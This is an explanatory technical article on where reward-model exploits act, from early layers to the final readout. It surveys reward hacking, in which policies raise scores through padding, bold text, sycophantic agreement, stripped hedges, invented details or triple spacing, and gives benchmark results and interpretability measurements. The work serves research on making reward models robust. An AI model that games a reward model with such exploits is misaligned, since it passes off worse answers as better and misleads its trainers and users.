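# Where in a reward model's depth exploits take effect: early layers or the final readout

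## How does a reward model turn text into a score, and what would it mean for an exploit to act early or late?

A reward model is a language model adapted to grade text. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score, which should be higher for better responses. The score stands in for human judgement when asking people every time would be too slow. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second language model, the policy, writes responses, and training adjusts the policy's weights so that its responses score well. In best-of-N selection, a developer draws N responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score.

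Both uses search for high-scoring responses, but a high score does not always mean a good response. An exploit is a change to a response that raises its score without making it better, such as padding it, agreeing with whatever the user believes, adding extra headings and bold text, or even inserting meaningless strings. Dozens of layers lie between the text and the score, so an engineer who wants to stop an exploit has to decide where to intervene. The early layers register surface cues, which are features such as length or bold text that correlate with preference but don't themselves make a response better. After the last layer, one set of weights turns the model's final internal state into the score. A fault in those weights is easy to repair, but if the fault is in the internal state they receive, fixing it may require new data and new training.

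### From preference pairs to a score

A reward model is trained on comparisons in which human or AI annotators mark which of two responses to the same prompt they prefer. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952, turns these marks into a training signal. It gives every response a positive strength p, and the probability that response i beats response j is p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e^r, where r is the score, turns this into σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so only differences between scores matter. A lead of 0.4, for example, gives the higher-scoring response about a 60% chance of being preferred under the model.

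The loss for one pair is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). It is 0.69 when the two scores tie, 0.05 when the chosen response scores 3 points higher, and 3.05 when it scores 3 points lower. Training lowers the average loss over many thousands of pairs. The loss depends only on the two scores, not on why one response was preferred. If the chosen response is longer more often than not, a model that rewards length gets a lower loss than one that ignores it. Surface cues usually get into the score this way.

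*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the usual way to build a reward model, which is to take a pretrained language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with a linear map to a single number. That number is the score, and the model computes it in a single pass through the network.

In that pass, the model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each. Every layer then adds to these vectors in two steps. Attention copies information from earlier token positions to later ones, and a small feed-forward network, or MLP, transforms each position separately. The running total at each position is called the residual stream, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes transformers in these terms. The vector at the last token, after the last layer and a final normalisation,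 is the final hidden state, h. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a widely used open reward model, has 32 layers, and its h has 4,096 entries.

The linear map at the end is the reward head. It holds a weight vector w of the same size as h, the reward direction, and usually a constant b:

r = w·h + b

The dot product multiplies each entry of h by the matching entry of w and adds up the results. Because h is itself a sum, the score splits into pieces. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, builds a software library on this split: the score equals w·(token embedding), plus w·(output) for every attention step and every MLP, plus b. One qualification concerns the normalisation, which divides the whole vector by its own size, so the pieces add up exactly only once that divisor is held constant. (The same step also limits how high any score can go, which matters for meaningless strings.)

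The standard method applies the head only to the model's output at the last token and discards the outputs at all other tokens, in both training and use, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes. A bold heading in the third line of a response can therefore affect the score only if attention carries information about it to the last token.

Some developers instead prompt a language model to compare two responses and write out a verdict. Such a judge has no reward head and no w, so the algebra below does not apply to it. ArmoRM, another open reward model, has a head with 19 objectives and mixes them differently for each prompt, so it has no single reward direction. Nadaf uses the average of the 19 as an approximation.

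### What separates two scores

Take two responses A and B to the same prompt and subtract one score from the other. The constant cancels:

Δr = (w·h_A + b) − (w·h_B + b) = w·(h_A − h_B) = w·Δh

The score gap depends on w and on the shift Δh between the two final hidden states. After training, w stays the same for every response the model scores, so an exploit can change the score only by changing h.

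That movement also begins before any layer has run, because the vectors differ at the first position where the tokens differ. The last token is typically the same end-of-text marker in both responses, so its starting vector is identical, but the first attention layer can already bring differences into it. All exploits therefore change representations from the first layers on, and the change reaches the score through w, so asking whether an exploit acts early or late, taken literally, doesn't distinguish one exploit from another. It is more useful to ask where the fault lies, by asking whether some other w would have ranked the two responses correctly given the shift that the exploit produced in h.

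A hack often shifts h mostly in directions that w ignores, which leaves room for a different w. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, paired good responses with "hacked" versions that mostly kept the same length and structure but contained one planted flaw, and compared the average shift Δh with w in eight reward models. The cosine between the two, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, averaged −0.05 over all the pairs used for this estimate and 0.24 over the pairs in which the hacked version had won. The second figure is bound to be positive, since a hacked response wins exactly when w·Δh is positive. But at a cosine of 0.24, about 94 per cent of the squared length of the shift lies at right angles to w, where the head gives it no weight. The cosine does not show whether that unused part marks the flaw reliably enough to build a better w from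 it.

### Three ways for the score to go wrong

A hidden state with two entries is enough to show the possibilities. Suppose the hidden state is h = (quality, length), the readout weights are w = (1, 0.3), and the bias is b = 0. A good answer at (2, 1) scores 2 + 0.3 = 2.3. A padded answer at (1.5, 4) is worse but scores higher, at 1.5 + 1.2 = 2.7. Setting the length weight to zero changes the scores to 2.0 and 1.5, which restores the right order. The table applies the same fix to two other exploiting responses.

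| What is wrong | Good response | Exploiting response | Scores with w = (1, 0.3) | Scores with w = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue separate from quality, wrongly weighted | (2, 1) | (1.5, 4) | 2.3 against 2.7 | 2.0 against 1.5 |
| Cue lies along the quality direction | (2, 1) | (2.5, 1) | 2.3 against 2.8 | 2.0 against 2.5 |
| Bad response not distinguished | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 2.3 against 2.3 | 2.0 against 2.0 |

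The padded answer is an **error in the readout**. The final hidden state holds quality and length apart, and the only mistake is the 0.3. Length in real reward models behaves roughly like this. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, took the average difference between the final hidden states of wordy and concise correct answers, treated it as the length direction, and removed from h whatever lay along it. This operation, null-space projection, reduced the length bias with little cost to accuracy elsewhere, and it also worked on biases about hedged wording and, in most of the models, about the order of answer options. They applied it to h and left w alone, but the distinction is empty here. For a direction p of length 1,

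w·(h − (p·h)p) = (w − (w·p)p)·h

so cleaning the hidden state and editing the head give identical scores. Liu and colleagues do the latter, and leave every layer below the head as it was.

The row with (2.5, 1) describes a flattering answer. Its real quality is 1.5, but agreeing with the user has added 1 to the entry that records quality. An honest answer of quality 2.5 would produce the same vector. Setting the length weight to zero doesn't help, because length isn't the cause of the error. Changing the quality weight doesn't help either, because any positive value keeps the flattering answer ahead and a negative value would rank bad answers above good ones everywhere. This is an **error in the representation**, because no change to the weights can separate the exploiting response from a good one.

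In practice, the cue and quality directions rarely coincide exactly, but they can partly overlap. Suppose w points along quality and the cue direction makes an angle θ with it. Projecting the cue out leaves a fraction sin²θ of the original sensitivity to quality, which is all of it at 90 degrees, a quarter at 30 degrees and none at 0. Below some angle, the repair does more harm than the exploit. Fein and colleagues place agreement with the user in this range. Their projection could not reduce the models' preference for agreement with a mistaken user without also reducing their preference for agreement with a correct one, or causing some other loss. This result is evidence only about the one direction they removed, and a better-chosen set of directions might do more.

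In the bottom row, the final hidden state contains no trace of the flaw, so the two answers tie under every possible w and any irrelevant difference decides which scores higher. One extra sentence of padding moves the flawed answer to (2, 2), which scores 2.6. Setting the length weight to zero removes this bonus but only restores the tie. This is also an error in the representation, but fixing it requires the layers to represent the flaw, whereas the flatterer's case requires them to separate two things.

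The training loss gives one reason to expect such blind spots. For the head, a training step changes w in proportion to (1 − σ(Δr))·Δh, where Δr and Δh are the chosen answer's reward and hidden state minus the rejected answer's. The first factor measures how wrong the model was about the pair. The second is the difference between the two hidden states, which does not measure error. In the toy space, the good and padded answers lie 3.04 apart. Two answers that differ only by 0.1 in quality lie 0.1 apart, so at the same level of error they move w one thirtieth as much. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) derives this relation exactly for the head and, under a smoothness assumption, as an upper bound for the layers beneath it. The paper also measures the effect on RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models. Pairs in the reasoning category, where a correct solution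 may differ from a broken one by a single logical error, lay closest together and produced the weakest updates. Safety pairs, where one response refuses and the other complies, lay much further apart. A large enough weight in the right place could still separate two close but distinct hidden states, so the result explains how a blind spot could survive training but does not prove that the information is missing.

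### The same question in image classifiers

The distinction between a bad readout and a bad representation comes from earlier work on images. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where 95 per cent of the birds appeared against the matching background. Accuracy was 73.8 per cent on the worst-scoring combination of bird and background. When the same network was shown the birds on plain grey, it reached 93.7 per cent on its worst group, so it had learned to recognise the birds but was giving the background too much weight. Retraining only the last layer, on a small set with balanced backgrounds, recovered most of the lost accuracy. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) then found that the advantage of a specialised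 method for robust training came largely from better weights in the last layer, not from better features.

This does not always hold. Kirichenko and colleagues found that when an easy cue (a handwritten 0 or 1) predicted the label perfectly and the feature that mattered was hard (a photograph of a car or a truck), the hard feature could no longer be decoded well from the network's last features. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that last-layer retraining on medical data helped but left the model susceptible to the spurious cue. *Freeze then Train* (2022) argues from theory that ordinary training learns the features that matter only if they are tied to the label with much less noise than the spurious ones are.

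Preference data don't guarantee that. Annotators disagree about quality, and judging it is more like classifying the photograph of a truck than the handwritten digit. Given the image results, an error in the readout is only a sensible first guess for a reward model.

### Four meanings of "where"

Even when we know which of these kinds a fault is, "where is the exploit?" can mean four things, and the answers can differ for the same exploit. Suppose layer 2 of a reward model counts the words in the response and records the count on an axis to which w gives no weight. Layer 30 copies the count to another axis, which w weights at 0.3. As before, the padded answer has length 4 and the good one has length 1.

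Length is encoded from layer 2 onwards, so a linear probe, which is a direction fitted to distinguish long responses from short ones, would find it at every layer after that. It is written along w only at layer 30, which contributes 1.2 to the padded answer's score, while layer 2 contributes nothing. Changing it at either layer changes the score. Replacing the output of layer 2 with its output for the short answer, a method called activation patching, lowers the score by 0.9, and doing the same at layer 30 has the same effect. Where a correction works best depends on what else uses the length count. If layer 15 uses it to check whether a response keeps to the user's word limit, then deleting the count at layer 2 breaks that legitimate judgement, while zeroing the 0.3 in w leaves it intact.

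Studies of real models tend to answer one of these questions and invite conclusions about another. Probing is the clearest example. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) froze a range of reward models and fitted classifiers to their final hidden states. For a reward model built on Mistral-7B, the classifier told verbose from succinct responses 81.2 per cent of the time and correct from incorrect ones 74.5 per cent of the time. For a Mistral-7B chat model tested for comparison, the figures were already 72.0 and 62.5 per cent. Much of the information about verbosity is therefore present without any reward training, and finding it does not show that the score depends on it. The figures also need care because three reward models from different families all scored exactly 82.2 per cent for verbosity, which could happen if the classifiers were mostly giving the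 more common label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, urges the same caution about drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information.

A component's contribution along w can differ from its causal effect on the score, in practice as well as in the toy example. Nadaf computed both for the same components of two reward models and found that ranking components by one did not usefully predict their ranking by the other. An early component can add almost nothing along w and still have a large effect, because later layers build on its output. A component can also contribute a lot along w but have little causal effect. If several layers carry the same information, patching one of them may barely change the score because the others compensate.

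Least intuitively, the layer with the largest causal effect may not be the best place to make a correction. The best evidence for this comes from ordinary language models. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) took 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J could complete correctly. They located the layers that carried each fact by patching, which meant restoring clean activations in a run with a corrupted prompt. They then edited the weights at various layers to overwrite the fact. At layer 6, the usual place for such edits, the correlation between where a fact seemed to be stored and how well the edit worked was −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the location results raised that to 94.8 per cent. Some layers were good places to edit whatever the fact. Overwriting a stored fact differs from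 removing a reward model's bias towards length, so the result may not carry over in full. Still, it means researchers can't assume that a repair belongs at the layer where patching a reward model has the largest effect. To find the best depth for a correction, they have to try corrections at several depths and compare what each one breaks.

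## Which features of a response raise its score without making it better?

Researchers have studied length, formatting, agreement with the user and a confident tone the longest. With newer benchmarks and automated searches, they have also found stranger exploits, such as extra spaces between words. Many of these features shift the score of a single response only slightly, but they matter because training and selection enlarge small errors.

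### How selection enlarges a small error

In the earlier toy reward model, the score is quality plus 0.3 times length. Suppose that quality and length are independent and normally distributed across a policy's responses to one prompt, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 3. The length term in the score then has a standard deviation of 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, compared with 0.5 for quality. Each term's share of the gain from selection equals its share of the variance, which for length is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.25), or 76 per cent. If a developer draws 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will on average be 1.82 above the policy's mean, with 1.39 of the gain coming from length and only 0.43 from quality.

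The damage therefore depends on the cue's weight multiplied by how much the policy's responses vary in it. A cue that never varies can't affect which response is selected. In this example, quality still improves slowly as N grows, but if the correlation between length and quality were below about −0.56, quality would fall while the score kept rising.

Reinforcement learning goes further, because it changes what the policy writes. The usual method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the policy to maximise

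R(x, y) − λ · KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

where R is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from where it began, and λ sets the price of moving. The penalty discourages text that the starting policy would hardly ever write, including gibberish that happens to score highly. At the exact optimum, a response's probability is proportional to its starting probability times e^(R/λ). Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, used λ = 0.04. At that setting, a lead of just 0.1 in score makes a response about 12 times likelier, relative to its rival, than it was at the start. Real training stops short of the optimum, but it pushes in this direction.

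Some ways of raising the score are also easier for a policy to learn than others. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, point out that adding bold text is much easier than improving an answer's content. In online training, the reward model labels new responses from the current policy, so each round starts from text that already contains more bold.

### Length

Earlier researchers noticed that RLHF makes responses longer, but mostly treated this as a side effect. Singhal and colleagues tested how much of the gain in reward score came from length. On WebGPT, a dataset of questions with long-form answers, PPO raised the average response length from 100 tokens to 230. They sorted responses into bands 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each band. Improvement among responses of similar length accounted for only 2 per cent of the total gain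 on WebGPT, compared with 27 per cent on a dialogue dataset and 53 per cent on technical questions. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few responses from before and after training fell into the same bands, but it was still only 15 per cent in a run with a stronger KL penalty.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded the policy for approaching a target length. Simulated annotators preferred the resulting policy to the starting one 56 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for the policy trained on the real reward model. The annotators may have favoured length, but that can't fully explain the result, because choosing the longest of eight responses from the starting policy produced longer text and won only 48 per cent of comparisons.

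WebGPT's annotators chose the longer response in only 55.7 per cent of pairs, yet the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length among responses to the same prompt. Balancing the training pairs by length removed the correlation but lowered the model's accuracy from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, close to guessing. On this dataset the model had apparently learned little besides length. Length still affects current reward models, though Fein and colleagues found that several newer ones penalise verbose answers.

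### Formatting

Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of formatting by taking responses that contained a pattern, such as bold text or a list, and removing only that pattern. A reward model unaffected by formatting would score the original higher in about half of the 200 pairs for each pattern. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, an open reward model, scored the original higher in 95.5 per cent of pairs for bold text and 68.5 per cent for lists, but only 15 per cent for emojis. ArmoRM, a multi-objective reward model, was almost neutral on lists but scored the bold version higher in 98 per cent of pairs.

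A reward model can learn to prefer a format from very little data. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on pairs from which they had deleted every example containing lists, and it preferred lists 51 per cent of the time. After they added pairs favouring lists, equal to 0.7 per cent of the data, the rate rose to 77.5 per cent. Adding the same proportion of pairs favouring bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5 to 88 per cent. The model preferred bold 57.5 per cent of the time even after they had deleted the examples with bold text, so filtering the data did not fully remove the bias.

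The effect of formatting also depends on the prompt. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) measured this effect in Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. Turning text into a list changed the score by only 0.02 on average over a broad mixture of prompts, but added 2.30 when users asked for a how-to guide. A list often makes a how-to guide easier to follow, so part of that increase may be deserved.

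### Agreement and confidence

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined preference data for the origin of flattery. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset for 23 features, then fitted a regression to predict the human choice from the labels. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although no single feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred.

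On a set of 266 misconceptions, the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 preferred a response that endorsed the misconception to a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. The comparison favoured the flattering responses, because each was the best of 4,096 attempts and the corrections gave no details. When the corrections explained the mistake, the reward model usually preferred them, but for the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the flattering response 45 per cent of the time.

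Best-of-N selection against this reward model reduced two of the three kinds of flattery that Sharma and colleagues measured, including the repetition of users' mistakes, which increased during reinforcement learning. Agreement competes with other features that the model rewards, such as truthfulness, so the result depends on which responses the policy produces. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrows the original explanation further. In three preference datasets, preferred responses validated the user somewhat more on average, but ties were common and the largest margins often appeared where agreement was appropriate. Training on such data gives a reward model some incentive to reward agreement, but the model must also learn when agreement is appropriate.

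Confidence poses a similar problem because it makes a correct answer better but a wrong one worse. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers and found that all five reward models they tested preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same answer with it. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 per cent.

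*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (ICLR 2026) reports a test of preference models on pairs of responses that differed in length, structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. The models favoured the version with the exaggerated feature in more than 60 per cent of cases.

### RewardHackBench

If longer responses score higher, a test of any other exploit has to keep length constant. Liu and colleagues did this for most of RewardHackBench, which they built alongside *HARVE* and which contains 1,203 pairs of sound and hacked responses covering 13 patterns. For 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two attorneys wrote or revised the questions and sound answers, a language model rewrote each answer to introduce one flaw, and law students reviewed the results. The hacked versions averaged 1.01 times the length of the originals. The other 419 pairs come from LLMBar, an existing test of instruction-following,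 and do not control for length in this way.

Liu and colleagues tested eight open reward models on 967 of the pairs and kept the rest to develop their correction. Overall, the models preferred the sound response in 67.5 to 84.1 per cent of pairs. The table gives the range across the eight models for each pattern. The first eight patterns come from the length-matched professional part.

| Pattern | What the hacked response does | Lowest rate of preferring the sound response (%) | Highest rate (%) |
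|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up sources | Cites invented cases or statutes | 33.9 | 98.4 |
| Legalese padding | Uses heavier legal language without adding substance | 60.9 | 87.0 |
| Citation inflation | Adds citations that do not support the point | 46.3 | 95.5 |
| Missing elements | Omits part of a legal test | 45.7 | 78.6 |
| Burden inversion | Puts the burden of proof on the wrong party | 87.1 | 100.0 |
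| User-aligned reasoning | Bends the reasoning towards what the user wants | 51.4 | 98.6 |
| Safety disclaimers | Gives legal disclaimers in place of an answer | 64.3 | 98.6 |
| Hedge stripping | Drops words such as "likely" and presents conclusions as certain | 21.4 | 77.1 |
| Neighbour drift | Answers a similar but different prompt | 44.8 | 90.3 |
| Instruction drift | Follows an altered instruction | 43.5 | 95.7 |
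| Confident errors | States false things fluently | 61.7 | 80.9 |
| Subtle errors | Contains real flaws beneath polished writing | 88.0 | 95.0 |
| Crafted distractors | Engages the reader but ignores the instruction | 43.5 | 87.0 |

The averages hide very different weaknesses. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B scored the sound response higher in every burden-inversion pair, but in only 21.4 per cent of the hedge-stripping pairs. Size offered limited protection. The largest model, with 20 billion parameters, averaged 79.9 per cent, lower than the 82.8 per cent averaged by a 3-billion-parameter model.

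Each professional pattern has at most 70 test pairs, so guessing is an unlikely explanation only for rates of about 38 per cent or lower. Most of the rates in the 40s could be chance, but the 21.4 per cent is too low to be. The same model also chose the hacked response in all 20 of the hedge-stripping pairs that Liu and colleagues had set aside for training.

A rate far below 50 per cent rules out a blind spot in GRM's final hidden state, because GRM could not prefer the wrong version so consistently unless that state differed between the two versions. The fault could still be an error in the readout, or the confident wording could lie along the model's quality direction. A blind spot would produce a rate near 50 per cent, like some of those for missing elements, but strong preferences for the right version in some pairs and the wrong one in others could produce the same rate.

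### RM-Bench and its three splits

RM-Bench varies substance and style separately. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, a different group from the one behind *HARVE*, collected 1,327 prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety, each with a correct and an incorrect response. For most prompts, one model, GPT-4o, wrote both responses, so the reward model can't succeed by recognising the stronger writer. Each response comes in a concise version, a detailed plain-text version and a detailed version with Markdown formatting. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt:

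| Correct response | Incorrect: concise | Incorrect: detailed | Incorrect: detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In the Easy split, the correct response also has the richer style, so a preference for style helps. In the Normal split, the styles match. In the Hard split, the incorrect response has the richer style, so the reward model has to favor correctness over style. A reward model that ignored style would be about equally accurate on all three.

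In 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best overall average of nearly 40 models. It scored 89.0 per cent on Easy, 74.7 on Normal and 46.6 on Hard, where guessing would give 50. On Hard mathematics it scored 28.4. In 2026, Liu and colleagues ran the Hard split on the eight models from RewardHackBench. The averages ranged from 44.4 to 69.4 per cent, and the best of these models scored only 51.9 per cent on code.

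In one RM-Bench example, another open reward model barely penalized an error, and a small style bonus outweighed the penalty. A correct one-sentence account of Schrödinger's cat, which mentions quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the sentence wrong, but the score fell only to 4.47. Adding an empty closing clause to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66. Without that clause, the correct sentence would lead by only 0.01.

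### Using a language model to look for biases

All of these tests begin with a person who suspects a particular cue. Wang and colleagues (ICML 2026) instead used a language model to find candidate cues. They showed it responses from several models to prompts on one topic, along with the responses' scores, and it proposed features that might explain the ranking. Another model then edited responses to add each feature while changing as little else as possible.

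For each feature, the researchers calculate the average change in the reward model's score and how often a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the edited response. A feature counts as a bias if it raises the score but the judge does not prefer the edited response. The language model then proposes variations on the most promising candidates. After several rounds, the researchers test the remaining features on new prompts, using three different editing models.

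For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the search covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidate features, of which 10 passed the final statistical tests for both the reward model and the judge. The oddest, triple spacing between words, added between 1.0 and 1.3 to the score on questions about politics, depending on the editing model, while the judge preferred the spaced-out version 2 per cent of the time. A typing error in one response had prompted the false idea that the reward model gave misspellings higher scores, and later variations led to repeated words and then to extra spaces.

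Another candidate was an unsourced quotation from a named official, which led the researchers to test invented content more generally. On questions about events that never happened, adding plausible false details raised the score by 2.52 on average. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response with that lead has a 93 per cent chance of being preferred, but the judge preferred the responses with invented details only 15.6 per cent of the time.

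Some of the other findings depend more on the judge's taste. One of the ten was a suggestion that people distressed by a conspiracy theory speak to a mental health professional, which some readers would consider helpful. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a later method that keeps a proposed bias only if the reward model's ranking of the original pair differed from a human's and edits to the response confirm the explanation.

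A bias that such a search finds may never affect a policy. Wang and colleagues note that some of the biased text is very unlike what a policy normally writes. If a policy never produces triple spaces, best-of-N selection cannot select them, and reinforcement learning has no examples of them to reinforce. Bold text and long answers are more immediate risks because policies already produce them.

### Why scores do not reveal the layer responsible

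Each of these tests measures only a difference in score, w·Δh, which does not show whether the error is in the readout w or the representation h. In the toy model, a padded answer at (1.6, 4) and a flattering one at (2.5, 1) both score 2.8, but the padded answer exploits an error in the readout, while the flattering one exploits an error in the representation.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, triple spacing added 2.37 to the score when users sought support for a conspiracy theory and subtracted 3.68 when they wanted a work email. The readout vector w is the same for every prompt, so the spacing must shift the final hidden state differently in the two cases. Some computation below the head therefore combines the spacing with the kind of request. This could happen in any of the model's 32 layers, and finding out which requires measuring the activations.

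## At which layer does the preference between two answers appear?

To find out which layers produce a score, Nadaf took three measurements inside two reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM. Two of them, projecting each layer's state onto w and splitting the score into one term per component, show the preference for one answer over another appearing in the last few layers. The third, activation patching, had by far its largest effect in the first layer on one of the pairs tested. Much of this conflict comes from how the measurements work.

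### Applying the reward head before the last layer

Every layer ℓ leaves a vector h^(ℓ) at the last token. It has the same size as the final hidden state, so the reward head can be applied to it early:

r^(ℓ) = w·h^(ℓ) + b

Nadaf calls this the Reward Lens, after the logit lens, which does the same in ordinary language models with the weights that predict the next word. For a pair of answers, what matters is the gap at each layer:

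Δ^(ℓ) = w·(h_chosen^(ℓ) − h_rejected^(ℓ))

The crystallisation depth is the first layer at which the score gap between the two answers has the same sign as the final gap and is at least half as large, expressed as a fraction of the model's depth. If the gap in a 32-layer model ends at 4 points and first reaches 2 points at layer 29, the crystallisation depth is 29/32, or about 0.9.

Nadaf ran this on about 695 RewardBench pairs per model, and the table gives the averages.

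| Category | Pairs | Skywork: depth | Skywork: final gap | ArmoRM: depth | ArmoRM: final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 200 | 0.90 | 6.4 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Safety | 200 | 0.90 | 9.4 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Correctness | 200 | 0.91 | 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity | 95 | 0.93 | 5.2 | 0.68 | 0.05 |

In Skywork, the gap between the two answers typically reaches half its final size only at about layer 29 of 32, in every category. ArmoRM reaches that point in earlier layers, and the depth varies much more from pair to pair, with standard deviations of 0.22 to 0.34, compared with 0.06 to 0.13 for Skywork. Nadaf attributes this to ArmoRM's 19 objectives.

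ArmoRM's depths may instead be an artifact of the definition. They rise in exactly the order of its final gaps, from correctness (0.02) to safety (0.10). The definition counts the first time the gap passes half its final value, so when the final gap is close to zero, a small fluctuation in an early layer is enough. A gap that ends at 0.02 "crystallises" at layer 5 if it reaches 0.01 there, even if it then disappears until the end. ArmoRM's reward direction is also only an approximation. For both reasons, the Skywork figures are more reliable.

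### One term per component

Component attribution applies the earlier split of the score to a pair of answers. Apart from the effect of the final normalisation, the gap is a sum with one term for each attention step and each MLP:

Δr = Σ_ℓ (w·Δattn^(ℓ) + w·Δmlp^(ℓ))

Here Δattn^(ℓ) and Δmlp^(ℓ) are the attention and MLP outputs of layer ℓ at the last token for the chosen answer minus those for the rejected answer. A 32-layer model has 64 such terms.

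Nadaf ranked the components by the size of their contributions. In both models, the last MLP was among the top ten in at least 192 of 200 pairs for each of helpfulness, safety and correctness. A component picked at random would be in the top ten in about 31 pairs. In Skywork, the next most frequent components were also MLPs from the last four layers. The pattern was less uniform in ArmoRM, where the second most frequent component on safety pairs was the MLP in layer 12.

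Adding up the terms through layer ℓ gives Δ^(ℓ), so the Reward Lens is a running total of the same contributions. If the largest ones come last, the total has to reach its halfway point late. Large contributions from late layers are therefore not independent support for the late crystallisation depths.

The ranking is also little evidence of why a model prefers an answer. Nadaf found that any two of the four categories shared at least nine of Skywork's ten leading components. In ArmoRM, they shared six to eight. Because Skywork's list barely changes between safety and verbosity, it shows where the model writes its score, whatever the reason for that score, and cannot single out an exploit.

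### Swapping activations

The measurements so far only observe the model. Activation patching changes its computation. Nadaf runs the reward model on the chosen answer, replaces the output of one attention step or MLP with its output on the rejected answer, lets the later layers recompute, and records how far the score falls:

effect = r(chosen) − r(chosen, with one component's output from rejected)

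Noising inserts a component's output from the rejected answer into the run on the chosen one, to test whether the high score depends on that component. Denoising does the reverse, to test whether the component's output from the chosen answer is enough to raise the rejected answer's score. Noising all 64 components takes about 30 minutes per pair on one A100 GPU, compared with 5 to 10 seconds for the other measurements. Nadaf ran noising on one pair in each of three categories per model.

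For the helpfulness pair in Skywork, the two rankings have nothing in common at the top:

| Rank | Contribution along w (reward units) | Effect of patching (reward units) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Last MLP: 5.60 | First MLP: 30.31 |
| 2 | Second-to-last MLP: 1.90 | Second MLP: 11.53 |
| 3 | Third-to-last MLP: 0.91 | First attention step: 6.09 |

For the correctness pair, the largest patching effects came from attention steps in layers 9, 11 and 14, at 13 to 16 units each, so the peak in the first layer does not hold generally even within Skywork.

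Nadaf computed the rank correlation between the sizes of the 64 components' contributions and the sizes of their patching effects. For Skywork it was −0.45 on helpfulness, −0.26 on correctness and −0.07 on safety, an average of −0.26. ArmoRM's three values averaged −0.03. Nadaf attributes the mismatch to redundancy, which protects the score when a late MLP is disturbed but not when an early layer is. In the library's documentation, Nadaf advises users to explore with the observational tools and confirm important claims by patching, which is sound advice only if the patching is reliable.

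### Why a preference shows up late along w

Training optimises the final value of w·h and puts no direct pressure on earlier layers to write anything along w. In the earlier toy example, the Reward Lens would show no length bonus until layer 30, even though the model had counted the words at layer 2. Some of the lateness therefore comes from the measurement, because crystallisation depth marks when a preference reaches a form the head can use, which may be long after the model has computed it.

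Nadaf notes a smaller problem, that the lens skips the final normalisation at intermediate layers, and reports that including it makes little difference to the depths. But normalising a vector doesn't translate it into the last layer's coordinates. The tuned lens, a refinement of the logit lens, deals with this in language models by training a separate readout for each layer, but Nadaf's lens has no such step.

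Readouts fitted to earlier layers can work well. *SparseRM* (2025) describes a small reward head trained on features from a single intermediate layer of a language model. In Gemma-2-2b-it, layer 13 of 26 performed best on average. In *Layer by Layer* (2025), some intermediate layer beat the final one on nearly every text-embedding task. Neither result comes from a model trained with a reward head, whose last layers may have adapted to that head. Still, the results make it hard to believe that the first 28 layers of Skywork hold no usable preference.

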